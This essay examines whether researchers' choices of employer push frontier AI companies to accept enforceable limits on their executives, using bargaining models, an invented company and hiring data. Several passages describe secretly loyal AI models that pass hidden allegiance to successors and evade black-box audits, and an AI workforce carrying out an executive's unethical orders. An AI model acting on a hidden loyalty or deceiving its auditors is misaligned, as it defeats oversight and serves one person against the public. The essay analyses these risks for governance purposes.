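# Do safety-minded researchers' choices of employer push AI companies to limit their leaders?

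## What counts as a limit on an AI company's leaders

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their technical staff include capabilities researchers, who mainly work to make AI systems more powerful, and safety researchers, who mainly work to make those systems safe or to measure their dangers. A researcher who distrusts a company's management can turn down its job offer, resign, or threaten to resign. Some people in the field hope that enough of these choices will push companies to accept limits on what their chief executives and other top managers may do.

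Whether safety-minded researchers' choices of employer have pushed AI companies to limit their leaders depends heavily on what counts as a limit. Here, a limit means a rule that restricts what a company's top executives may do and that someone else can enforce. A chief executive's promise to behave well doesn't count, however sincere, and neither does an internal policy that the chief executive can rewrite.

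### Why some researchers want limits

The worry about an AI company's leaders is that they could use an AI that obeys them to take too much power, whereas much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that slip out of human control or outsiders who misuse them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the worry about leaders in an email to his fellow founders, writing that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and AI Futures Project quotes it in its October 2025 essay *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*.

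*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines at length how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It names the leaders of AI projects, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to try. Its argument assumes AI systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, cyber attack and political strategy, which no company had when the paper was written.

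Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. They also cite soldiers who would not join coups and employees who exposed their own companies. An AI workforce that obeys one person would remove this check, and a company could end up with such a workforce without anyone planning it. In one of their scenarios, a company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow every legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints as well, but management says these would harm productivity, so the system will carry out orders that are unethical but legal.

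By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the technical work at at least one company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts and "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. Inside the companies, people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do. Pistillo and colleagues are worried about AI that escapes control, not about executives who abuse it, but their account of who still makes decisions is relevant to executives too. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Engineers still have some say, since humans set the direction of research and can object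 to an order that looks wrong, but they see less and less of the work.

A leader might also want the AI's obedience to stay hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It gives an executive at an AI company as one example of such an actor. Davidson and colleagues describe how the loyalty could spread without any human engineer taking part. A chief executive tells the AI systems that do the company's research to build it into the next model. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. After some generations, the company is selling models that carry the loyalty to government departments and armed forces.

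In April 2025 they judged deception by AI models to be basic and easy to discover, and thought that anyone inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would struggle to keep colleagues from noticing. According to the position paper, however, researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and these escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only how a model responds. These demonstrations fall far short of a secretly loyal army, but they mean that passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

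The remaining concern is leaders' access to powerful models and computing power. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public versions would refuse. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reasons to let fewer people use the strongest ones. The chief executive is least likely to lose access, and could also direct more computing power to a private project. Davidson and colleagues expect employees to find it hard to prevent either. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also singles out company leadership because senior executives have direct access to training infrastructure and helpful-only models.

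Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the figure "very made up". He based it on a couple of uncertain steps, assigning each a chance of about 40%, and included coups by a president as well as by a company. Members of the AI Futures Project guessed that a chief executive has a 2% to 20% chance of becoming dictator if AI systems do not take over by themselves. The two estimates are not independent, since the AI Futures Project drew heavily on the coups report and thanked its three authors for comments.

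Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that a company that asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail, because staff talk, and that two rival companies could audit each other's models. Both points weaken the case for limits, which also have drawbacks, since reviews slow researchers down and logs can be used as evidence in court. But coups are not the only reason for limits. Davidson thinks it quite likely that chief executives will use their influence over AI to increase their own power in smaller ways, and he sees few effective checks on them in practice.

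### What a limit looks like

Most of the following come from the recommendations of Davidson and colleagues, who offer them as proposals.

- A board or trust that can dismiss the chief executive. They ask for strong, independent boards with authority to oversee the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with power to elect part of its board, is a variant of the idea. A board that the chief executive picks is not much of a check.
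- Logging and second approval for executives' use of internal models. The company records what executives ask its most powerful models to do, and someone outside their control reads the record. Sensitive steps, such as research that could produce a model without safeguards, need another person's signature. The AI Futures Project would apply to the chief executive the ordinary security rule that people get only the access their job requires. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, also on LessWrong, asks for strict control of access to the training process, "including for executives".
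- Audits for hidden loyalties. Independent auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code behind both. Davidson and colleagues want access this deep because inserting a secret loyalty may take unusual techniques, which are easier to spot in code and data than in the finished model's behaviour.
- A reporting channel that bypasses the chief executive. An employee who receives a suspicious order can take it to the board or a regulator, with protection against retaliation.
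- Outside evaluators, who test the models and check whether the company's account of them is true. An embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, sees the most.
- Power to stop a release. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that let a government veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. A board committee could hold a similar power; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions, is the kind of body that might.

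Some of these limits depend on tools that do not yet work well. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) reviewed the defences against secret tampering with AI models, including tamper-proof logs and audits of training data and of the models themselves, and judged all of them "significantly underdeveloped". A company could commission an audit in good faith and still miss a secret loyalty in its model.

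The list also mixes ways to discover that an executive has broken a rule, such as logs, audits, evaluators and reporting channels, with ways to do something about it, such as boards and vetoes. Enforcing a rule requires both, so the means of discovery count as limits only if what they reveal reaches someone with the power to act. A log that only the chief executive's subordinates read does not inform the board, and an evaluator who discovers a breach but can only write a memo to the person responsible does not limit that person.

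Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. They respond that some, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control, and that removing others would provoke people who benefit from them. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so even a removable safeguard helps by preventing one. That is plausible, though hard to test. Their observation that some rules are harder to undo than others is more useful for judging what a company has conceded. Laws are hard to pass and repeal, whereas a company can quickly adopt or drop an internal policy.

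### Four results that are easy to confuse

Pressure from researchers may lead a company to give staff more freedom to speak. The company might release former employees from non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise it, or promise not to punish people who talk to the press. Outsiders then learn more about what goes on inside, and executives face a somewhat higher risk of embarrassment, but they can still do everything they could do before.

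A company may also adopt safety procedures for its models, such as tests before each release or a document like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. These procedures limit the leaders only if the leaders need someone else's consent to amend or waive them. Even when they don't limit the leaders, they can prevent accidents and may benefit the public more than any change to the board.

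A company may also change its public conduct by turning down a military contract, supporting a bill it used to oppose, or postponing a product. Such a decision can matter a great deal, and researchers may deserve the credit for it, but it doesn't limit the company's leaders, because they made it and can reverse it.

Only a rule that others can enforce against a company's leaders fully counts as a limit on them. Other results can develop into one. A right to speak becomes part of a limit when the listener can dismiss the chief executive, and a testing procedure becomes a limit when an independent body can block a release that fails it. The name of a new policy or committee is therefore weak evidence of a limit, and it is more useful to find out who can say no to the chief executive.

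### Four questions, and an invented case

Real cases can be sorted by four questions: what did the researchers ask for, what changed, what other pressures were at work, and who can enforce the change against the leaders? Comparing the request with the outcome helps avoid mistaking an easy concession for what the researchers wanted. Asking about other pressures helps avoid crediting them with a change that a regulator, customer, lawsuit or rival brought about.

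At Larkfield AI, an invented company, fifteen safety researchers tell the board in writing that they will resign within three months unless the company logs executives' use of its unrestricted internal model and requires an outside director to approve any training run that an executive orders privately. Ten weeks later, Larkfield frees its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, publishes a new safety policy, and starts to log everyone's use of the internal model. The logs go to the head of security, who reports to the chief executive. During the same ten weeks, hackers break into Larkfield's systems, and its largest customer, a bank, refuses to renew its contract until the company keeps better logs.

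The researchers asked for two limits, logging and an outside director's approval. They got only the logging, plus two things that were not in their letter. Even the logging may owe more to the bank, which wanted it and could withhold money. Board minutes from before the bank's demand might help to separate the two influences. So might a clause that covers executives by name, since a bank worried about hackers would have had little reason to ask for one. A head of security who found something alarming in the chief executive's logs would have to report it to the chief executive. Larkfield's leaders are therefore under no new limit, although the company has more freedom of speech and a better procedure than it had in the spring.

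The case would be different if the logs went to a committee of outside directors whom the chief executive could not remove and who could cut off her access to the model. Larkfield would then have accepted a limit on its leaders, because someone else could enforce the rule. Since the bank would still be involved, it would be as uncertain as before whether the researchers caused the change. Researchers can have little to do with a limit that a company accepts, and the concessions they do win may not limit anyone at the top.

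The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave for Microsoft unless three directors resigned and reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff directed this threat at the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, so the threat of leaving can work against limits on leaders as well as for them.

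## Why the threat of leaving might or might not move an employer

Discussions of this question usually borrow their terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave it (exit) or complain from within (voice). Customers exit by buying from a competitor, and employees by resigning. Voice can be anything from a quiet word with a manager to a petition. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied this distinction to AI researchers and quoted Hirschman's account of voice as an effort to "change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs".

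The option of exit can strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could easily work elsewhere. But actual departures can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's failings tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who complained most effectively. In one of Hirschman's examples, the parents who care most about education move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. An AI company could lose its internal critics in the same way if its most worried safety researchers resign after losing an argument about a release. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant an attachment to the organisation, slows these departures because loyal members stay and argue for longer, though it helps only if leaders believe that those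 members might eventually leave.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman that deals with public goods, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but less so in between. A plausible reason is that members who cannot leave put all their effort into voice, whereas when leaving is possible but difficult, the most influential members go and the others are stuck. AI companies probably fall in this middle range. A celebrated researcher can find another job within days, but a junior colleague whose visa depends on the employer may be afraid to look.

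Distrust can cost an employer money even if nobody resigns. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) recounts Adam Smith's view that the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same area tend towards equality. A more unpleasant job therefore has to pay more to attract the same people, and economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. In the economist Sherwin Rosen's version, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), employers with good working conditions can also pay less than average. If researchers distrust an AI company's leaders, the company should therefore have to pay more for the same staff or settle for weaker ones.

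The premium a company must pay to attract researchers who worry about who controls it depends on the last person it needs to hire, not on the most worried person in the field. If a company needs 200 researchers and 1,000 qualified people don't care who controls it, it pays no premium. The premium is also hard to see in wage data because, as Healthcare Economist points out, the most capable workers usually have the best conditions as well as high pay. A large salary at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that researchers distrust its leaders, since it may only reflect the researchers' skill. Even a company that does pay a premium can either accept a limit on its leaders and save the money, or keep paying and leave its leaders as free as before.

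### When leaders would concede

Belfield takes a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to impose costs on the other side if it refuses to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Applied to researchers who want a limit, this gives a simple condition. Leaders concede when

number of scarce researchers × rise in each one's chance of leaving × cost of losing one > cost of the limit to the leaders

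The left side is the expected cost of refusing. "Scarce" means that the company cannot quickly hire someone as good. The cost of losing a researcher includes delays, the search for a replacement and whatever a rival gains by hiring the person who left. The cost of the limit includes slower decisions, any lost business and the value that the company's leaders put on being free to act as they like.

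Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 200 scarce researchers and loses $20 million each time one leaves. Its leaders would pay up to $1 billion to avoid a rule that lets an outside committee block their orders. If refusing the rule makes each researcher 5 percentage points more likely to leave, the company expects to lose ten more researchers, at a cost of $200 million, so the leaders refuse. If the increase is 30 points, it expects to lose 60 more, at a cost of $1.2 billion, so they accept the rule. The leaders would break even at an increase of 25 points, or 50 more departures.

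A small safety team has far less to bargain with. Suppose a company employs 30 safety researchers and would lose $5 million with each departure. If refusing a limit made all of them resign, when all would otherwise have stayed, the company would lose $150 million. The researchers therefore couldn't, on their own, win a limit that the leaders would pay $1 billion to avoid. But if a refusal raised each researcher's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be $30 million, enough to win a concession that the leaders would pay $20 million to avoid, such as a new testing procedure that they can waive. Executives will usually pay more to avoid rules that restrict them more, so a weak threat will tend to win concessions that don't limit anyone at the top.

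The safety team has the best chance of moving the employer if other researchers leave too. If all 30 members resign and their departure makes the 200 scarce researchers about 21 percentage points more likely to leave, the total cost passes $1 billion, almost all of it from losing people who work on something other than safety. How many capabilities researchers care about safety, and whether they would act on it, may therefore matter more than how strongly the safety team feels.

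The figures leave out several complications. The rise in the chance of leaving has to be a net figure, because some staff may prefer their leaders unrestricted, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023, and may be more likely to leave if the company accepts the limit. Losses can also grow faster than the number of people who leave, since a team can carry on after losing one member but may have to stop after losing eight. Leaders also bear only part of the cost of refusing. A chief executive who owns 5% of the company bears $60 million of a $1.2 billion loss but keeps all the personal power that the limit would have removed. Unless investors or the board push her to concede, she may keep refusing long after the limit would be better for the company as a whole.

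Leaders can also try to buy researchers off. In the same invented company, a $2 million bonus for each of the 200 researchers would cost $400 million. If it persuaded them all to stay, it would be much cheaper than either losing them or accepting the limit. People who object on principle are harder to buy off, so their threat to leave is stronger than that of colleagues who mainly want better terms.

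This sort of reasoning can show when pressure could work, but only evidence from actual cases can show whether it did. Nobody outside a company knows how much its leaders would give up to avoid a limit, and the leaders have reasons to mislead. Before a concession they may exaggerate how much they would lose by it, and afterwards they may prefer to say that it was their own idea. Even if every figure were public and the condition held, other pressures might explain the concession.

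### The case that AI researchers have unusual power

Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues in *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings essay, that researchers have more power over AI than the chief executives who get the attention. He attributes this to supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but work at an AI company is closer to science, often requires doctoral-level training, and involves larger clusters of chips than anyone has managed before. An accomplished technologist once told Bahat that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat accepts that the number has grown, but thinks very few people can push the frontier further and that losing them could be fatal to a company.

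He also thinks staff would use this power differently from their bosses, because staff hear more criticism, have less pride at stake when they change their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. Besides protection for whistleblowers, staff could ask, for example, for a representative on the company's board or a works council, a formal body through which staff advise executives. Only the board seat would come close to limiting the company's leaders, and the other directors could still outvote the staff representative.

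Bahat concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that people who resign are replaced, often by people with similar ideas. If the replacements are just as worried about AI as the people who left, this last concession helps his argument, because exit does not deprive the company of critics as Hirschman feared. But the company's ability to replace them is hard to reconcile with the claim that losing staff might be fatal. Bahat reports that executives at AI companies agree with him in private, but readers have to take his word for it.

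Five years earlier, Belfield had reached a similar view more systematically. He examined five economic conditions that affect workers' bargaining power and judged that four favoured AI researchers. Their employers' products needed constant maintenance, and many served consumers, who might react to bad publicity. The companies could not run on a skeleton crew of less skilled staff. Demand for talent exceeded supply, and researchers seemed fairly willing to act together. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, was unfavourable because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) restates the case based on workers' skills, mobility and scarcity, but it relies partly on Belfield, so it adds little independent support.

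DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said much the same in public. Belfield quotes him saying in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers can do is to "vote with their feet" and refuse to work with companies whose outcomes they disagree with. His reason was that researchers were scarce. Fortune (2026) described well-known researchers still leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, Anthropic and start-ups of their own. So researchers can leave, but those who want limits on leaders also need a company that limits its leaders more. If every frontier company gives its chief executive the same freedom, moving between them hurts the old employer without rewarding any company for accepting a limit.

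### Reasons to expect less

Bahat's 100 people were those who could build a state-of-the-art model, which mostly describes capabilities researchers. A company that loses them may fall behind its rivals, whereas one that loses safety researchers can often still release its next model on time, perhaps even earlier. Sceptics even suspect that companies employ safety teams partly to keep their capabilities researchers happy, in which case a safety team has leverage only because those researchers want it there. That is probably too strong, since safety staff also do work that customers and regulators expect, and they know things that would embarrass a company if they became public. But the sceptics are right that people can be hard to hire without their departure doing the company much harm. Very few people may be able to find hidden goals in a model, but a chief executive who doesn't much want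 those goals found can do without those people.

Leaving can also cost the researcher money. In a later essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. Pay at AI companies reverses much of this. Staff receive part of their pay in shares or share-like units that they earn over several years, and someone who resigns usually gives up whatever she has not yet earned. Vested equity, the part she has already earned, can also hold her back if she cannot sell it freely, because its value still depends on the company she is thinking of criticising. A rival can make up for some of the loss with a large offer, but a university or a charity usually can't, so equity discourages people from leaving the industry more than from moving within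 it.

Equity also gives staff a financial reason to oppose limits on their leaders. Someone whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares will hesitate to ask for a committee that can delay the company's products.

Even researchers who all want the same limit may fail to press for it. In the invented company, one researcher who resigns costs her employer $20 million, a fiftieth of what its leaders would pay to avoid the limit. She alone bears what she loses by leaving, while everyone benefits if the limit is adopted, including colleagues who said nothing. Each researcher therefore does best by staying quiet while the others protest, and if they all reason this way, nobody protests. One remedy is a conditional pledge, under which 60 people agree to resign only if all 60 sign, so that nobody leaves alone. Hirschman's essay offers another reason for optimism. He thought he had underrated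 voice, because the effort of speaking up can sometimes become a benefit when people value taking part in a cause for its own sake. This may explain why many employees sign petitions when one more signature makes little difference. They would have to value taking part more to give up several years of equity.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies have real limits on their leaders. A job applicant can read a company's safety policy, but she cannot see whether anyone independent reads the executives' logs or whether the board would dare to block a release. If she cannot tell a binding rule from a well-written announcement, both attract her equally, so a company that adopts the rule would restrict its leaders much more without recruiting any better. Public legal documents reduce this problem, as would an embedded evaluator who may publish. Staff know more than applicants do, but many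 of them see only their own team.

Researchers can block a change more easily than they can obtain one. In an appendix, Belfield treats AI researchers who object to military work as veto players, a term from political science for people whose agreement a change requires. If a government and a company's management want researchers to start building autonomous weapons, the researchers can prevent it by refusing. But leaders already have the freedom that a new limit would take away, and they can keep it by rejecting the limit. Researchers would have to make rejecting it damaging enough that leaders give in, which is harder than declining to do a piece of work. Success against a contract is therefore weak evidence that the same staff could win an enforceable rule.

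Safety-minded researchers may not want binding limits on their leaders. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were sceptical of red lines, fixed points that AI development must not cross, and preferred measures to make companies more transparent. They were discussing the automation of research, not executives' powers, but if their preference also applies to executives, pressure from researchers will tend to produce disclosure rather than binding rules.

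### Whether the leverage is about to expire

All this assumes that companies need human researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automating research would reduce that need and could leave fewer people in control of AI development. If AI systems can do most of what a researcher does, the company loses little when she leaves, so threatening to leave gives her little influence over it.

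The workforce at leading AI companies is already shifting from people to AI agents. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. By August, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure activity, and an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. But Pistillo and colleagues also report that frontier companies expect AI agents to start developing their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

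*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which draws on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while academics were systematically sceptical of the idea. Company researchers' views deserve to be taken seriously because they see the latest systems first, but they also work among managers who encourage the idea. If the academics are right, researchers' leverage over their employers could last much longer than the companies' timetables imply.

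Automation may also give some researchers more bargaining power before it takes that power away. Work can move only as fast as its slowest step, and Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. When a few people hold up thousands of agents, each of those people becomes more valuable. Suppose that automation reduces the invented company's 200 scarce researchers to 20, but that losing one now costs $100 million. To win the limit, each of the 20 would need to become 50 percentage points more likely to leave, equivalent to ten extra departures in total, compared with 25 points for each of the 200. A joint threat is easier to organise among 20 people, but the leaders can choose which 20 to keep, and have good reason to pick people who don't make threats. The company also has a strong incentive to automate these people's jobs next, because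 they hold up the work.

Some writers expect stock-market listings to end researchers' leverage too, but the effect of a listing is less clear than that of full automation. A private AI company depends on a fairly small group of investors and on staff who could take their skills to a rival. Once it lists its shares, its leaders also answer to many shareholders who watch quarterly revenue and may see a safety delay as lost income. But a listing also lets employees sell their vested shares, so the most influential employees may find it much easier to leave. A public resignation could also lower the share price within hours, which would make losing a prominent critic more expensive.

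Belfield foresaw a more gradual decline. He argued that experts have most influence while an issue is new, technical and uncertain, and that AI researchers' influence might shrink as the terms of the debate became fixed and the subject more political. On this view, researchers could lose influence even while companies still need them. If their leverage is going to decline, researchers should prefer limits that don't depend on it, such as a legal right for trustees to dismiss directors, to a chief executive's promise to consult staff, which she can break once she no longer needs them.

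### Joining, staying or leaving

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Those in favour of joining say that frontier companies have the most capable models, the most computing power and many of the best colleagues, so some safety research is much easier to do there. If worried people stay away, they argue, the companies will fill the same jobs with people who worry less, and capabilities researchers will hear fewer safety concerns from colleagues. Employees may also be the first to see serious misconduct and report it, and only they can threaten to leave.

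Opponents of joining reply that most jobs at these companies speed up AI development whatever the employee intends. Safety research can have the same effect, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product, and a respected safety team makes the company look more responsible. Opponents also doubt that a new recruit would learn of a serious danger in time, since companies reserve sensitive information for senior staff, and a recruit who does speak out may never see such information again. Salary, friendships and daily conversation may also change her mind for reasons she would have rejected before she joined. Every capable person who joins also makes her colleagues a little less scarce, which makes the bargaining condition harder to meet.

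For a safety-minded researcher already at a company, the best argument for staying is Hirschman's point that the people most likely to object tend to leave first. If she resigns, the company loses one of the people most likely to oppose a dangerous decision, and she may no longer even hear about that decision when it is made. Automation strengthens this argument, because the few people who still approve training runs and releases will matter more than any of the thousands who once wrote code. But the same argument applies every year. Someone who can always say that next year's decision will matter more may never leave, and once her managers realise this, they can ignore her.

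Leaving immediately hurts the company and shows that other people's threats may be serious. It can also free a researcher to speak in public, advise a government or start a rival organisation. Bahat thinks that when people leave to found companies, they put pressure on their former employers by showing that another approach is viable, although they may also add another competitor to the race. The case for leaving is strongest for a capabilities researcher who is hard to replace, since her departure slows the work that worries her. It is weaker for a safety researcher if nobody else is checking for a particular danger and her managers would be content not to replace her.

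Much of the dispute therefore depends on facts about the particular researcher and company, which general advice can't settle: how good the next candidate would be, whether managers have ever changed a decision because of an objection, and what else the researcher could do with her time. It also matters whether the company knows why she made her choice. A researcher who resigns over a specific rule can tell the board why, but managers never learn about people who decided not to apply. An applicant who turns down a job because nobody can overrule the chief executive puts more pressure on the company if she gives that reason.

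## Experiments, surveys and hiring data on how researchers choose employers

The bargaining condition depends heavily on how much more likely researchers are to leave when their leaders refuse a limit. If researchers choose employers only for pay, colleagues and computing power, a refusal won't make them more likely to leave, so they have no leverage. The best experiments on whether people care about an employer's ethics involve other kinds of workers, mostly in short, low-paid online jobs. The data on AI companies show where people went but not why.

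### What people give up for an employer they prefer

Of the workers in these studies, postdoctoral biologists are the most like AI researchers. Differences in ability distort simple comparisons of their salaries. Many of them receive several job offers before accepting one, so Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, held ability constant by comparing the offers each person received. Suppose one firm offers a biologist $90,000 and lets her publish her research, and another offers her $105,000 and doesn't. If she chooses the first, she gives up $15,000 to publish. Stern found that offers with more room for science came with lower pay, even when he excluded offers from universities.

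This finding is better evidence about AI researchers' wish to publish than about their views on governance. Publishing builds a biologist's reputation and helps her find her next job, whereas a rule that lets a board dismiss the chief executive benefits her no more than anyone else. Stern also studied job offers, which indicate how much less employers pay when they offer scientific freedom, but not how many scientists would turn down a job without it.

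*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two randomised experiments on whether people will work for less if an employer seems socially responsible. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. She recruited 500 workers in the United States and kept 434, after dropping people who had probably taken part twice or had not paid attention. Of these, 342 read about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not. They all then named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting images. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to people who had said they would accept it, so anyone who named a higher minimum than they would really accept risked losing the work.

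Workers who had read about the gifts asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference, 11% or 12% depending on the method, was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. They asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when they hadn't read about the gifts, but less than 1 cent more when they had.

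Burbano's second experiment took place on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers where a typical job pays hundreds of dollars. A real start-up advertised data-entry work and received 79 usable bids. Applicants who had read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' $131. A few very high bids account for much of this gap. When Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap shrank to $33. The message also promised customers excellent service, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from that of the rest of the message.

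In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They randomly varied the wage they offered to more than 1,100 job seekers, between $11 and $15 an hour, and whether the job seekers read about the firm's social responsibility. Reading about it raised the application rate by 24% or 25%, while a raise from $11 to $15 increased applications by about 32%. They call the two effects comparable in their abstract, but by their own figures the message had about three quarters of the effect of the raise. They also estimate, from a statistical model of the work that followed, that people recruited through the advertisement with the social responsibility message produced each unit of output at about 25% lower cost.

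A Mechanical Turk worker who accepts less from a generous employer gives up about two cents, whereas an AI researcher may give up years of equity. The employers' good deeds were also mostly charitable, and someone who likes a company's donations may have no opinion about who can dismiss its chief executive. But two of Burbano's results might still apply to AI companies. In her first experiment, the best workers responded most, and AI companies compete hardest for the best researchers, though her second experiment supported this result only weakly. Also in the first experiment, workers who took the gifts as a sign that the company would treat its own workers fairly tended to ask for less pay, while feeling good about the employer had no clear link to the pay they asked for. This is only a correlation, but Burbano suggests that even selfish people may prefer a responsible employer. Likewise,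 a researcher who never thinks about coups might prefer a company with a strong board because she expects such a company to keep its promises to her.

Applicants asked for less pay from both of Burbano's companies, although the first did not exist and the second had only shown them a statement of its good intentions. This supports the earlier worry that a well-written announcement may recruit as well as a binding rule, in which case competition for staff might not produce binding limits.

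Researchers would also have to accept very large pay cuts for the savings to outweigh leaders' strong opposition to a limit. Suppose the 200 scarce researchers in the earlier invented company each earn $2 million a year, and all of them would take 12% less if its leaders accepted the limit. The company would save $48 million a year and need almost 21 years to save the $1 billion that its leaders would pay to avoid the limit. If the researchers would take 44% less, it would save $176 million a year and need less than six years. The pay cut that AI researchers would accept could be anywhere between 12% and 44%, or well below 12%.

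### What staff say about their reasons

AI researchers' own accounts of how they choose employers can be misleading. Burbano cites studies in which people said they would give up part of their future pay to work for a responsible company, as well as evidence that hypothetical answers do not always match what people do when real money is at stake. Current staff at an AI company have another reason to mention its mission before their salary, since they own shares in it and benefit when it looks good, and former staff may want to justify leaving.

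Most public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on why AI company staff join, stay or leave comes from interviews and executives' remarks, which are not a representative sample. Fortune (2026) talked to several current and former employees for its account of Google DeepMind's staff losses, but people who agree to talk to a reporter may differ from colleagues who don't. The 25 interviews described earlier were about automating AI research, not the choice of employer. A useful survey would report how many people at each company received it and how many answered. It would also separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers, and recent recruits from early ones.

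Recent recruits may well have different motives. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article in Chinese, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned his staff that more and more people were coming for the money rather than the mission. The account is second-hand, and an executive who wants to protect a company's culture may exaggerate the threat to it. But one would expect the change he described, because people who join shortly before a stock-market listing can do so for the money alone, while those who joined when the shares might have ended up worthless needed another reason. If the proportion of staff who care about the mission falls as the company grows, a dispute over limits on its leaders would drive away a smaller part of the workforce than it would have a few years earlier.

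### Where people went

The most widely quoted figures on movement between AI companies come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and promotes itself partly through its hiring data. It used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each company's recruits who were still there after two years. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported another SignalFire measure from later that year, the number of engineers each company hired for every one it lost.

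| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 2.07 |

SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

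Differences in company size alone could produce these ratios. If a company with 4,000 engineers and one with 500 each lost 1% of them to the other every year, 40 people would move one way and 5 the other, a ratio of eight to one, even if nobody preferred either company. SignalFire accepts that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger team whose members had worked there longer. It also didn't give the number of people behind each ratio, which may be small. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, listed Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, and did not include OpenAI.

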